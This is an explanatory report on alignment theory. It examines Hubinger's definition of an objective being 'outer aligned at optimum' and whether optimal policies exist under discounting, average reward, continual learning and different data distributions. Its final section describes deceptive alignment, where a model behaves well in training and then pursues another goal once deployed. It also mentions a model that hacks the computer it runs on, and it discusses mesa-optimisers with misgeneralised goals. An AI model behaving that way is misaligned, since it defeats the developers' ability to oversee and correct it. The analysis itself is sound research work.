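# Defining outer alignment by the optimal policy for a loss function, and whether the definition is well-posed

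## What does it mean to call a loss function outer aligned?

In AI safety research, outer alignment is the fit between the objective developers train an AI system on and what they want the system to do. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more precise definition, under which an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned, meaning that the model is at least trying to do what people want. The definition covers only these optimal models, not whether training would ever produce one or how a model that falls somewhat short would behave.

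### How a loss function picks out a model

The builders of a machine-learning system take a model with many adjustable parameters, choose a loss function that scores the model's behaviour (lower is better), and tune the parameters to reduce the score, rather than writing the system's rules by hand. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of telling cats from dogs in pictures. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, so the model maps 30,000 numbers to a single label, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Tuning means looking for the parameters with the smallest loss on a set of labelled pictures. When the task is a sequence of actions, as in a game or a maze, builders usually write down a reward and maximise it, which is called reinforcement learning. The loss there is built less directly, to push the model towards high reward, but for the definition of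 outer alignment a reward is a loss with the sign flipped, so "objective" can refer to either.

The usual tuning procedure is gradient descent. It computes how a tiny change to each parameter would alter the loss on a batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces that loss fastest, and repeats. Hubinger described this as a local search in a July 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. The search starts from one setting of the parameters and improves on it, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the best setting, and two runs from different starting points can end with different losses. Training therefore passes through only a small fraction of the possible models, even though the loss ranks all of them.

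A loss usually ranks behaviour. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation it may meet. The picture sorter's policy gives an answer for every possible picture, and a chess program's policy gives a move in every position. Two networks with different parameters can carry out the same policy. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on a given objective, but the term means little until we specify which policies are being compared and how often each situation occurs.

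Hanada's pictures are split into two sets. The model trains on one and the builders test it on the other, because a model could memorise the training pictures, get every one right and still be useless on a new picture. Both sets often come from the same source, though, and the world outside may not resemble it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields. The detector may have come to rely on the grass, and then it misses a cow standing on sand. The training distribution is how often each situation occurs in training, and the deployment distribution is how often each occurs in use.

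Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put these pieces into one expression. Take a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over examples, and write $\ell(h,x)$ for the loss of model $h$ on example $x$. Learning then means looking for an $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the average loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]$$

as small as possible. The expression covers most of what AI developers do today. When a language model learns to predict text, $\ell$ measures how improbable the model made the text that in fact came next. In supervised fine-tuning, $\ell$ measures the gap between the model's predictions and the correct labels. In reinforcement learning, $x$ is a task and $\ell$ is the expected reward on that task with a minus sign in front.

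### Outer and inner alignment

A model can reach a low average loss and still do something nobody wanted, sometimes because the objective is flawed. A natural objective for a self-driving car is to imitate human drivers, with a better score the closer its planned path is to theirs. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that many people roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop, and a perfect imitator would do the same. More training would not fix this. They write that even the model with the lowest average loss in all of $\mathcal{H}$ may fail an important requirement, because the loss penalises the failure too lightly or because $\mathcal{D}$ gives too little weight to the situations in which it matters.

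In other cases the objective is fine, but the model has learned a different one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would still go to the door, but the second would go, just as competently, to the red objects.

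Their paper introduced "outer" and "inner" alignment as names for these two problems. It mainly discussed models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they internally search through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on some criterion. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. The objective that the developers train on is the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that performed well, and nobody writes it down. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

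A model with a low loss is not necessarily trying to lower it. Newcomers to inner alignment often assume that it is, which Hubinger called a leaky abstraction in the Future of Life Institute interview. The loss is part of the training procedure, not the model, and the only thing known is that gradient descent selected the parameters for good behaviour on the training distribution. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger made the same point with a maze whose end is marked by a green arrow during training. A model that seeks the end and one that seeks the arrow behave the same way in training, so which one the developers get depends on the training process's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others with equal scores.

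*Risks from Learned Optimization* limits the inner problem to mesa-optimisers, but Hubinger has since applied the distinction more broadly. In a later reply to readers, *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, he put the objective and the environment on the outer side, and the architecture, the optimisation procedure and the inductive biases on the inner side, whether or not the resulting model runs any search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", as do some economists between "external" and "internal" alignment.

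### From "aligning the loss" to "outer aligned at optimum"

In the 2019 paper, outer alignment meant aligning the loss function that developers write with the goal they have in mind. In January 2020 Hubinger, one of its authors, conceded that this was not well defined. If people's goal is to maximize some quantity $U$, the definition leaves unclear whether an aligned loss has to match $U$ exactly, up to constants of scale and offset, as in $L = b - aU$ with $a$ positive. He thought such a match nearly impossible to achieve.

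A loss that copies the goal can be a poor one to train on, so it may not even be the right thing to aim for. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) took a goal that is unusually easy to write down: finding pneumonia on chest X-rays when a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious loss penalises missed cases 99 times as heavily. They trained one network on that loss and another on an ordinary unweighted loss, then adjusted the second network's predictions to reflect the 99-to-1 weighting. The adjusted network did better even by the weighted measure, at every stage of training and in every run. They attribute this to the weighted loss pushing all predictions towards "pneumonia", which reduces the benefit of learning to tell patients apart more finely.

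One way out is to judge a loss together with a training method, and call the loss aligned if training on it with that method yields aligned models. Hubinger accepted this as a sensible notion but wanted one for the loss alone, because objectives tend to outlast the architectures and training methods used with them. For example, the field has steadily improved at training models to classify images, but plain convolutional networks, once the standard design for that task, soon gave way to better architectures. Work on a good objective may therefore carry over to later systems.

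So he defined a property that he called "outer aligned at optimum". In words, a loss has it if all the possible models that perform optimally on that loss are aligned with our goals, or at least trying to do what we want. In symbols, let $X$ be the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of possible outputs. A model is a function $M: X \to Y$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all such functions. A loss function $L: \mathcal{M} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives each model a single number. Write

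$$l^{*} = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} L(M)$$

for the lowest loss that any model achieves. Then $L$ is outer aligned at optimum if

$$\text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M} \text{ with } L(M) = l^{*},\ M \text{ is trying to do what we want.}$$

In this definition, $\mathcal{M}$ contains every function from inputs to outputs, including functions that no network could compute. When a reader objected that a loss can strictly be outer aligned only with respect to some class of models, Hubinger agreed. He wrote in the same reply that the class of all functions is "obviously too large" but keeps the definition fully general. The word "trying" comes from intent alignment, an existing notion that Autor and colleagues credit to Paul Christiano (2018). A system is intent aligned if it is trying to behave as the people deploying it intend, even if it misjudges a case or lacks some fact.

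Others took up the January wording. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, for instance, quotes it and argues that many prediction tasks meet the condition. In November 2020 Hubinger published revised definitions, under which an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. The limit is new, and a footnote explains that it means the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. For reinforcement learning, where data points are harder to separate, it means the model follows the optimal policy on the Markov decision process (MDP) it actually experiences. An MDP is the standard mathematical model of a task with actions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward, and the next state depends only on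 the present state and action.

Hubinger's looser statements do not always match these definitions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, an objective passes if a model that actually optimised for it would do something good. This describes a model that has the objective as its aim, whereas the written definitions cover any model with optimal performance, whatever its aim. The agent that heads for red things shows that a model can perform optimally on a given set of mazes without having the objective as its aim. By November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger was describing outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than oneself, without mentioning an optimal policy. This report examines the 2020 definition, in its January and November forms.

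### Counting paperclips

The standard example of a bad objective is maximising the number of paperclips. In the November 2020 post, Hubinger classed it as a failure of outer alignment because it is not an aligned objective even with unlimited data. A toy version shows how this follows from the definition, and why the definition includes the word "every".

Suppose a factory owner has an order for 1,000 paperclips and wants it filled without damage to the building. A control system can follow one of four policies, and the owner considers three loss functions. The first is the negative of the number of clips. The second is the distance from the order, $|\text{clips} - 1000|$. The third is that distance plus one point for each metre of heating pipe that goes into the wire machine.

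| Policy | Clips | Metres of pipe | Minus clips | Distance from order | Distance plus pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fill the order from the wire in stock | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B: fill the order from the heating pipes | 1,000 | 50 | −1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| C: run day and night on the wire in stock | 3,000 | 0 | −3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| D: run day and night, and melt the pipes too | 3,400 | 200 | −3,400 | 2,400 | 2,600 |

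If the loss is minus the number of clips, its minimum $l^{*}$ is −3,400, and only policy D reaches it. D wrecks the heating to make clips that nobody ordered, so this loss is not outer aligned. If the loss is instead the distance from the order, policy A, the one the owner wants, is optimal with a loss of 0. But policy B is also optimal and is not acceptable. The definition requires every optimal policy to be acceptable, so this loss is not outer aligned either. Adding the pipe penalty makes A the only optimal policy, so the resulting loss is outer aligned.

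It passes relative to these four policies. But a fifth policy that filled the order by melting down the owner's car would also score 0, and the loss function would then fail. The verdict on the plain paperclip count is less likely to change when policies are added, because a new policy can beat D only by making even more paperclips.

### Where outer alignment sits among the other conditions

Outer alignment on its own promises nothing about the model that comes out of training. The November 2020 post set out what else has to hold, as a chain of implications:

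- inner alignment ⟹ objective robustness
- outer alignment and objective robustness ⟹ intent alignment
- intent alignment and capability robustness ⟹ alignment

"Alignment" in the last line means impact alignment, which means that the system takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The remaining terms are defined using a system's behavioural objective, the goal that its behaviour appears to serve. The 2019 paper equated this with the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward from observed behaviour, would recover. A system is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned, and it has objective robustness if that policy is acceptable by the standard of its training objective. It has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the training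 distribution. Inner alignment is the special case of objective robustness for mesa-optimisers, with the mesa-objective in place of the behavioural one.

In the example of the mazes with red doors, the objective rewards the agent for reaching any door. If the operators want nothing else, the objective is outer aligned. An agent that heads for red things in the new mazes then lacks objective robustness, so it is not intent aligned. An agent that heads for doors everywhere but gets lost in bigger mazes is intent aligned but lacks capability robustness. If the operators instead want the agent to reach the exit, the objective is not outer aligned, and an agent that learns it perfectly will stop at the nearest door, even if that door belongs to a cupboard.

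Each of these implications holds in only one direction. An agent trained to reach any door might happen to learn to head for the exit, which would satisfy its operators. A loss that fails the test can therefore still yield an aligned model, and passing doesn't guarantee one. The test concerns whether optimal performance would be safe, so the rest of the argument has to establish that the actual model resembles an optimal one in the respects that matter.

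In an earlier version of this chain of definitions, Hubinger defined intent alignment in terms of outer alignment and outer alignment in terms of intent alignment. After a reader pointed out the circularity, he redefined intent alignment in terms of optimal policies. The November scheme therefore relies on optimal policies twice, for the training objective and for the behavioural objective, so any doubt about whether such policies exist, or what they are, applies to both.

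### What the definition takes for granted

The January formula relies on several assumptions. Writing $\min$ assumes that some model attains the lowest loss, and treating $L(M)$ as one definite number assumes a fixed data distribution. "Every $M$" assumes that people can survey all the optimal models, or at least establish something about all of them. "Trying to do what we want" must have a meaning that one can settle without consulting $L$. Finally, the definition is worthwhile only if the optimum matters for models that never reach it. Hubinger thought it did because a loss with an aligned optimum is less exposed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it hard.

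## Does every task have an optimal policy?

For a large class of tasks, some model does attain the lowest loss, as the January formula assumes. Call an MDP finite if it has finitely many states and finitely many actions. At each step $t$ the agent collects a reward $r_t$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is the expected discounted sum

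$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Let $v^{*}(s)$ be the supremum of these values over all policies, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Bounded rewards make this number finite, but they don't guarantee that any policy attains it. The theorem is that in a finite MDP a single policy attains $v^{*}(s)$ from every state $s$. Jamieson, in a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, states the stronger result that this policy can be stationary and deterministic, meaning it assigns one action to each state regardless of the time or what happened before.

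The lecture notes in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* give a short proof. Start from any guess $v$ at the values of the states, and improve it by looking one step ahead:

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r_a(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,v(s') \Big\},$$

where $P_a(s,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Applying $T$ to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them by a factor of $\gamma$ or better. Repeating it therefore drives every guess towards the same set of values, which turns out to be $v^{*}$. There are finitely many actions, so in each state some action attains the maximum, and a policy that always takes such an action earns $v^{*}$. Remembering the past doesn't help. From a given start, a memoryless policy can match the discounted time that any other policy spends on each pair of state and action, and so match its value.

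The argument is even simpler for a task that ends after a fixed number of steps $T$. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, such a task has finitely many possible histories, hence finitely many deterministic policies, and a finite set always has a best member. The same argument applies to the sorter of cat and dog pictures, because there are finitely many digital pictures of a given size and only two labels, and therefore finitely many functions from pictures to labels.

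Many classifiers output probabilities, and whether an optimal policy exists for them depends on which models are allowed. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and it is lowest at $p = 1$. If every picture has one certain label, some function gives that label a probability of exactly 1 and is therefore optimal. A network with the standard softmax final layer can only output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so a flexible enough network can always reduce its loss slightly further and never reaches an optimum. Hubinger's class of all functions avoids this particular problem because it includes the function that outputs exactly 1.

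### Waiting for a better day

An open-ended task may have no optimal policy. Suppose that on each day $n$ an agent can either stop and collect a single reward of $n/(n+1)$, or wait. Stopping on day 1 gives 0.5, on day 9 it gives 0.9, and on day 99 it gives 0.99. The supremum is 1, but no policy achieves it, because whatever day a policy stops on, stopping a day later would give more. The policies "stop on day 10", "stop on day 100" and "stop on day 1,000" are each better than the last, but the limit of this sequence is the policy that always waits, which earns 0.

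The philosopher John Pollock posed a version of this puzzle in a 1983 article in *Noûs*, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). He asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves with age forever.

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a more structured example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for $k$ days in a row may then take $k^2$ days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. If it lives for 420 days, its best plan is to work for 20 days and rest for 400. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would earn only 280. A longer life justifies a longer first stretch of work, and an agent with an infinite life can put off its holiday indefinitely and earn nothing, the worst possible result.

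Discounting restores an optimum to the stopping problem. Waiting from day $n$ to day $n+1$ multiplies the discounted reward by $\gamma (n+1)^2 / (n(n+2))$, which is greater than 1 as long as $(n+1)^2 < 1/(1-\gamma)$. The best day to stop is therefore the largest whole number no greater than $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

| Discount factor | Best day to stop | Reward collected that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.750 |
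| 0.99 | 9 or 10 (an exact tie) | 0.900 or 0.909 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.969 |
| No discounting | None | None |

The optimal policy now depends partly on the discount factor, and so does whether the objective is outer aligned. Suppose that waiting means leaving a furnace alight, and that the owner needs it out by day 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only optimal policy puts the furnace out on day 3, so the objective is outer aligned. With a factor of 0.999, the only optimal policy leaves it burning until day 31, so the objective is not outer aligned, even though the task and the owner's wishes are the same.

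Sometimes the discount factor represents a real feature of the environment. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list interest rates and the risk of sudden termination as examples. If the task has a fixed chance $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum, so a factor of 0.9 means the task lasts ten steps on average. They warn that a constant factor may be inaccurate when termination depends on the agent's state or actions. This applies to an AI system whose operators would switch it off for misbehaving.

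In other tasks the designer simply picks a number. Hutter observes that every form of discounting introduces an arbitrary time scale, which is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps for a constant discount factor $\gamma$. He considers letting the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age, much as people of age $k$ seldom seem to plan more than another $k$ years ahead, but is uneasy about limiting foresight from the outset. The shape of the discounting also matters. In the simulations of *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a growing horizon changed the time at which an agent went to collect distant rewards, and hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, could make an agent procrastinate.

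When an MDP has finitely many states and actions, the dependence on $\gamma$ ends once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, because some policy is optimal for every discount factor above a critical value. Dewanto and Gallagher describe such policies as Blackwell optimal. The stopping problem has infinitely many states, one for each day, and it has no Blackwell optimal policy because the best day to stop keeps getting later as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

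Discounting also doesn't help when there are infinitely many actions to choose from at a single step. RL Theory gives an example with one action for every positive number $a$, where action $a$ earns a reward of $1 - 1/a$. A larger $a$ always earns more, so there is no best action at the first step and no optimal policy under any discount factor.

### Averaging over the long run

Designers who don't want an artificial discount factor can maximise the average reward per step instead:

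$$g^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Finite MDPs have optimal policies by this measure too. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Csáji, 2010) notes that an optimal stationary policy may not exist when there are infinitely many states.

In the stopping problem, average reward makes every policy optimal, even the one that waits forever, because a single reward of at most 1 averages to 0 over an infinite future.

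The tie is one instance of a general defect. Hutter points out that changing finitely many terms leaves an infinite average unchanged, so an agent may do anything for the first $k$ steps and still have the optimal average, provided its early behaviour doesn't lower the average it can reach afterwards. Suppose a policy does harm worth −1 at each of its first million steps and then earns the maximum of 1 for ever. After two million steps its average is 0, after 200 million it is 0.99, and in the limit it is 1, the same as for a policy that never did harm. Both are optimal, so an average-reward objective fails Hubinger's test whenever an agent could do serious harm for a while and then recover, even if the reward measures exactly what people want.

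Control theorists worry about this for more ordinary reasons. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes average-optimal policies as "arguably not highly suitable in practice", because the average leaves out what happens before a system settles down. The standard remedy, bias optimality, is to subtract the long-run average from each step's reward and choose the policy with the largest sum of these differences. The harmful policy above falls short of the average by 2 at each of a million steps, so its bias is −2,000,000, while the harmless policy's is 0.

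A bias-optimal policy exists in every finite MDP, according to *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019). Hutter objects that outside finite MDPs the sum may not converge, which raises the original existence problem again in a slightly different form.

### Passing the test with no optimal model

If no model is optimal, then "every optimal model is aligned" is vacuously true. But the January formula, read strictly, doesn't determine whether the objective is outer aligned, because the minimum $l^{*}$ is undefined. The natural fix is to define $l^{*}$ as the greatest lower bound of the loss, or minus infinity if the loss has no lower bound. No model then satisfies $L(M) = l^{*}$, so the objective counts as outer aligned.

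The plain paperclip count failed the test when there were only four policies to choose from. Now suppose that for every number of paperclips, there is a policy that makes more. Then no policy is optimal, so the definition counts this standard example of a bad objective as outer aligned. A limited supply of matter would presumably cap the number of paperclips, but it would be odd if the outer alignment of an objective for a wire factory depended on how much matter the universe contains.

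A commenter on the January 2020 post argued, on other grounds, that no loss function could meet Hubinger's definition except "ones according to which no model performs optimally".

Requiring that at least one optimal model exist blocks the empty pass. The paperclip count then fails, as it should, but so does the stopping problem, even if the owner would be content with any day and waiting does no damage. The requirement therefore doesn't distinguish dangerous objectives that lack an optimum from harmless ones.

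### Settling for nearly optimal

A more informative repair is to consider near-optimal policies. For a margin $\varepsilon > 0$, a policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is at least $v^{*} - \varepsilon$. From a given start, such policies exist whenever $v^{*}$ is finite, by the definition of a supremum. In the undiscounted stopping problem with a margin of 0.05, stopping on day 19 or any later day is $\varepsilon$-optimal, but waiting for ever is not. RL Theory calls the absence of exact optima "just annoyance" for this reason. That view is fair if the goal is to compute a good policy, but less so if the goal is to know whether every policy within the margin is safe.

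The margin has to be smaller than the penalty for the least harm the factory owner cares about. The owner's third loss added one point per metre of heating pipe melted, so a margin of one point allows a policy that fills the order and melts a metre of pipe. If the machine can melt any fraction of a metre, no positive margin excludes all melting, though the owner may not mind losing a millimetre.

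Discounting makes matters worse, because it lowers the price of harm that comes late. Let good behaviour earn 1 a day and harmful behaviour 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that behaves perfectly for 100 days and then does harm every day for ever loses

$$\sum_{t=100}^{\infty} 0.9^{t} = \frac{0.9^{100}}{0.1} \approx 0.00027$$

out of a possible 10. A margin of 0.001 lets it in, and for any smaller margin a policy that turns harmful later still will do the same. So if harm remains possible at every date, a discounted objective with no end date can't pass the near-optimal test at any margin. Restricting the test to deterministic, memoryless policies in a finite MDP avoids this, since there are only finitely many and a small enough margin admits only the optimal ones. The price is that the test no longer covers a system that behaves differently after its hundredth day.

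The margin also has to be in value, and policies that are close in behaviour may not be close in value. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that the average reward need not be a continuous function of the policy. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step until an agent presses a button that permanently breaks the machine. An agent that never presses the button averages 1 per step. An agent that presses it with a probability of one in a billion at each step averages 0, although the two agents would look identical in any test of reasonable length.

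When the supremum is infinite, as with unlimited paperclips, no policy comes within any finite margin of it, so the near-optimal version of the definition is vacuously satisfied, like the original.

A finite horizon deals with most of these difficulties. If the task ends after $T$ steps and there are finitely many actions, an optimal policy exists, and a wasted or harmful step at the end counts as much as one at the start. The drawback is that, in the words of the Georgia Tech notes, "we do not care what happens after time $T$". An agent with a horizon of 30 days can leave the furnace burning on day 30 and still be optimal, however high the penalty for fire damage on day 31. Choosing $T$ also settles the stopping problem by stipulation, since the agent stops on whichever day is chosen as the last. Hutter found that a finite lifetime gave exactly the right behaviour in the holiday example,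 but was unsure whether the choice of horizon would be a marginal issue, as long as the number was large and simple, or a central one for any system that plans.

### Rewards with gaps in them

In the cases so far, every policy had a score, even when no score was the best. Outside a game or a simulator, a policy may have no score at all. In the comments on the November 2020 post, a reader asked Hubinger which MDP he meant, given that the world keeps changing. He replied that he meant the one the model encounters in deployment, and that change itself was no obstacle, because whatever changes can be treated as part of a more abstract state. This works, but a state that includes the date never recurs, so the MDP may no longer be finite. He then conceded that the original reward function might not be well-defined over the whole world, and wrote that outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept"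 in those situations.

Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the exit, and in deployment it can also climb out of a window. The designers specified rewards for the squares of the maze but not for the street outside. If an engineer assigns the street a reward of 0, climbing out at once may beat walking to the exit. If the engineer assigns it −1,000, no optimal agent climbs out, even in a fire. Either choice gives an optimal policy, but the policy depends on a number that nobody considered when writing the objective. If nobody assigns the street a reward, $L(M)$ is undefined for any model that leaves the building, and we can't say whether such a model beats the others.

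This seems a more serious limit than the missing maximum in the stopping problem, where people can at least use a margin to pick out policies to inspect. When designers have left some situations unscored, the people applying the definition have to finish writing the objective before they can ask whether it is aligned. A general-purpose agent may meet a great many such situations.

### Agents that never stop learning

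Some researchers in reinforcement learning question optimal policies as a goal for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts with a basis, a set of available ways to behave, such as all the settings of one neural network's parameters. An agent switches between members of the basis as it gains experience. If it eventually settles on one permanently, it has stopped learning. A task belongs to continual reinforcement learning, relative to that basis, if no optimal agent ever settles.

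Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world that switches at random among ten versions with different walls and rewards, with a 0.001 chance of switching at each step. The agent sees its position but not which version is running. They compared two learners that estimate how good each action is in each position. One kept correcting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other made smaller and smaller corrections until it converged. Over 250 runs, the one that kept learning earned the higher average reward. Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since any fixed policy that suits one version stops being optimal at the next switch.

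Abel and colleagues also prove that in such a task no member of the basis is optimal. If "model" in Hubinger's definition means a network with frozen parameters, no model reaches the score of the best learner. If it means the whole learner, with its entire history as the input, an optimum may still exist. Abel and colleagues treat an agent as a policy that depends on history, and define the best agents as those that maximise performance. They therefore argue against fixed solutions but keep the notion of optimality. The logical gap remains because their condition covers all optimal agents, so a task with no optimal agent meets it automatically.

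How much this matters in practice depends on how developers build their systems. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe that developers commonly train deep-learning systems in a separate phase and then deploy them with fixed parameters. They list ten desirable properties for an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted lifetime, without resets that undo the effects of its actions. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten. The finite theorems still apply to a fixed model that handles separate tasks of limited length, but they are less useful for a system that keeps learning in a world it can't restart.

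Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further and propose to give up optimal policies as a standard. A fixed optimal policy, they argue, would mark the end of learning, and an agent that can never return to an earlier state can't even estimate the expected reward that defines one. They would judge an agent by its regret in the situations it actually reached. Take some systematic change $\phi$ to the agent's choice of policies, for example "always use policy $\pi$ instead". Let $h_t$ be the agent's history up to step $t$, and let the return be the expected discounted reward from there over a long horizon. The regret for not having made the change is

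$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\text{return from } h_t \text{ with } \phi \;-\; \text{return from } h_t \text{ without } \phi\Big).$$

An agent is hindsight rational relative to a set of such changes if its regret for each change shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The definition assumes very little about the environment and does not require an optimal policy to exist.

However, it has a severe drawback as a replacement for optimality in a test of alignment. An agent could burn down the factory on the first day and then do as well as anyone could in the ruins. The comparison at the first step counts against the agent, but dividing by $T$ makes that one term vanish as $T$ grows. Every later comparison starts from a history in which the factory has already burned, so the agent ends up with no regret. Even the long-run average, which ignores any temporary harm, would reflect this loss,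 because the factory never produces anything again.

Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that two agents reach different situations, so a lower regret doesn't make one better than the other. They recommend their measure for judging whether an agent adapts well to the situations it reaches. An existing alternative, policy regret, compares what the agent earned with what another policy would have earned in the world that policy would have brought about. Policy regret would count the fire, but it requires knowing how a different history would have gone, and Bowling and Elelimy designed their measure to avoid needing that knowledge.

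## On which data must the policy be optimal?

The January formula treats $L(M)$ as a single number. But most losses score a model on one input at a time, so the definition must also specify which inputs count and how heavily. Requiring the model to be optimal on the training distribution, on the deployment distribution, or on every input it could receive gives three different definitions.

Suppose a controller lowers the barrier at a railway crossing. Its builders train it only by day, but it operates by day and by night. The line could flood but never does. In all conditions, the loss is 1 when the barrier is in the wrong position and 0 otherwise.

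| Controller | By day | At night | In a flood | Optimal on training data | Optimal on deployment data | Optimal on every possible input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Right | Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No | No |

If optimality is judged on training data, controller C is optimal. C will leave the barrier up for a night train, so the loss is not outer aligned. If it is judged on deployment data, only A and B are optimal. Whether the loss is outer aligned then depends on whether B counts as aligned, since B would do harm in a flood, but no flood ever happens. If it is judged on every possible input, only A is optimal, and the loss is outer aligned.

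When a loss scores inputs separately and some model is optimal on all of them, adding inputs can only remove models from the optimal set. That makes the test easier to pass for a loss that is right everywhere. But the remaining models follow the loss everywhere, including where the builders made a mistake. If they had got the loss's sign wrong for floods, every controller that was optimal on all possible inputs would raise the barrier for a train during a flood.

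### Wentworth's two cases

The alignment researcher John Wentworth used the training distribution in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He started from a short version of the definition that Hubinger had given in a comment, with the optimal policy as

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

and the objective outer aligned if $\pi^{*}$ is aligned with our true goals. Wentworth took the expectation over the training distribution. Now suppose that training produces a policy $\pi$ containing a malicious optimiser, and that $\pi$ behaves badly. There are two possibilities:

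- $\pi$ attains the maximum. Then an optimal policy is misaligned, so the objective was not outer aligned.
- $\pi$ falls short of the maximum. Then the training process failed to optimise fully.

So if the objective is outer aligned, a misaligned policy can only come from imperfect optimisation. Wentworth concluded that inner alignment is conceptually easy, because it only requires optimising fully, though this may be infeasible in practice. The remaining inner failures occur when something exploits a weakness in the search. His example was gene variants that bias which genes an organism passes on, and so spread even if they make the organism slightly less fit.

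Wentworth also took his example of an outer alignment failure, birth control, from evolution. Selection shaped people for reproductive success in an ancestral environment without birth control pills. A desire for such pills would not have reduced reproduction there, but it does today. Wentworth therefore attributed the failure to the gap between "fitness in the ancestral environment" and "fitness in the modern environment".

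He treated deceptive alignment the same way. A deceptively aligned model recognises that it is in training, behaves well until its developers deploy it, and then pursues some other goal. If its conduct in training was optimal, an optimal policy is misaligned, and the fault lies in the objective. A commenter made the same point, writing that marking each training input with a 0 and each deployment input with a 1 would turn "Be aligned" into "Be aligned during training".

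Hubinger replied that he had meant the expectation over all data, including any data the model receives in deployment. A deceptive model has to misbehave on some input, and it does not achieve the lowest loss on that input, so it is not optimal. On his reading, deception is therefore never an outer alignment failure. Another commenter pointed out that a model might return the correct output for every input while its computation hacked the computer it ran on. Hubinger responded by counting such effects as part of the output.

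Wentworth's argument is valid, but it is equally valid with Hubinger's expectation, because it uses only the fact that an outer-aligned objective has no misaligned optimum, whatever the data. The choice of data determines which of the two cases a failure belongs to. The deceptive model falls under the first case with training data and the second with deployment data.

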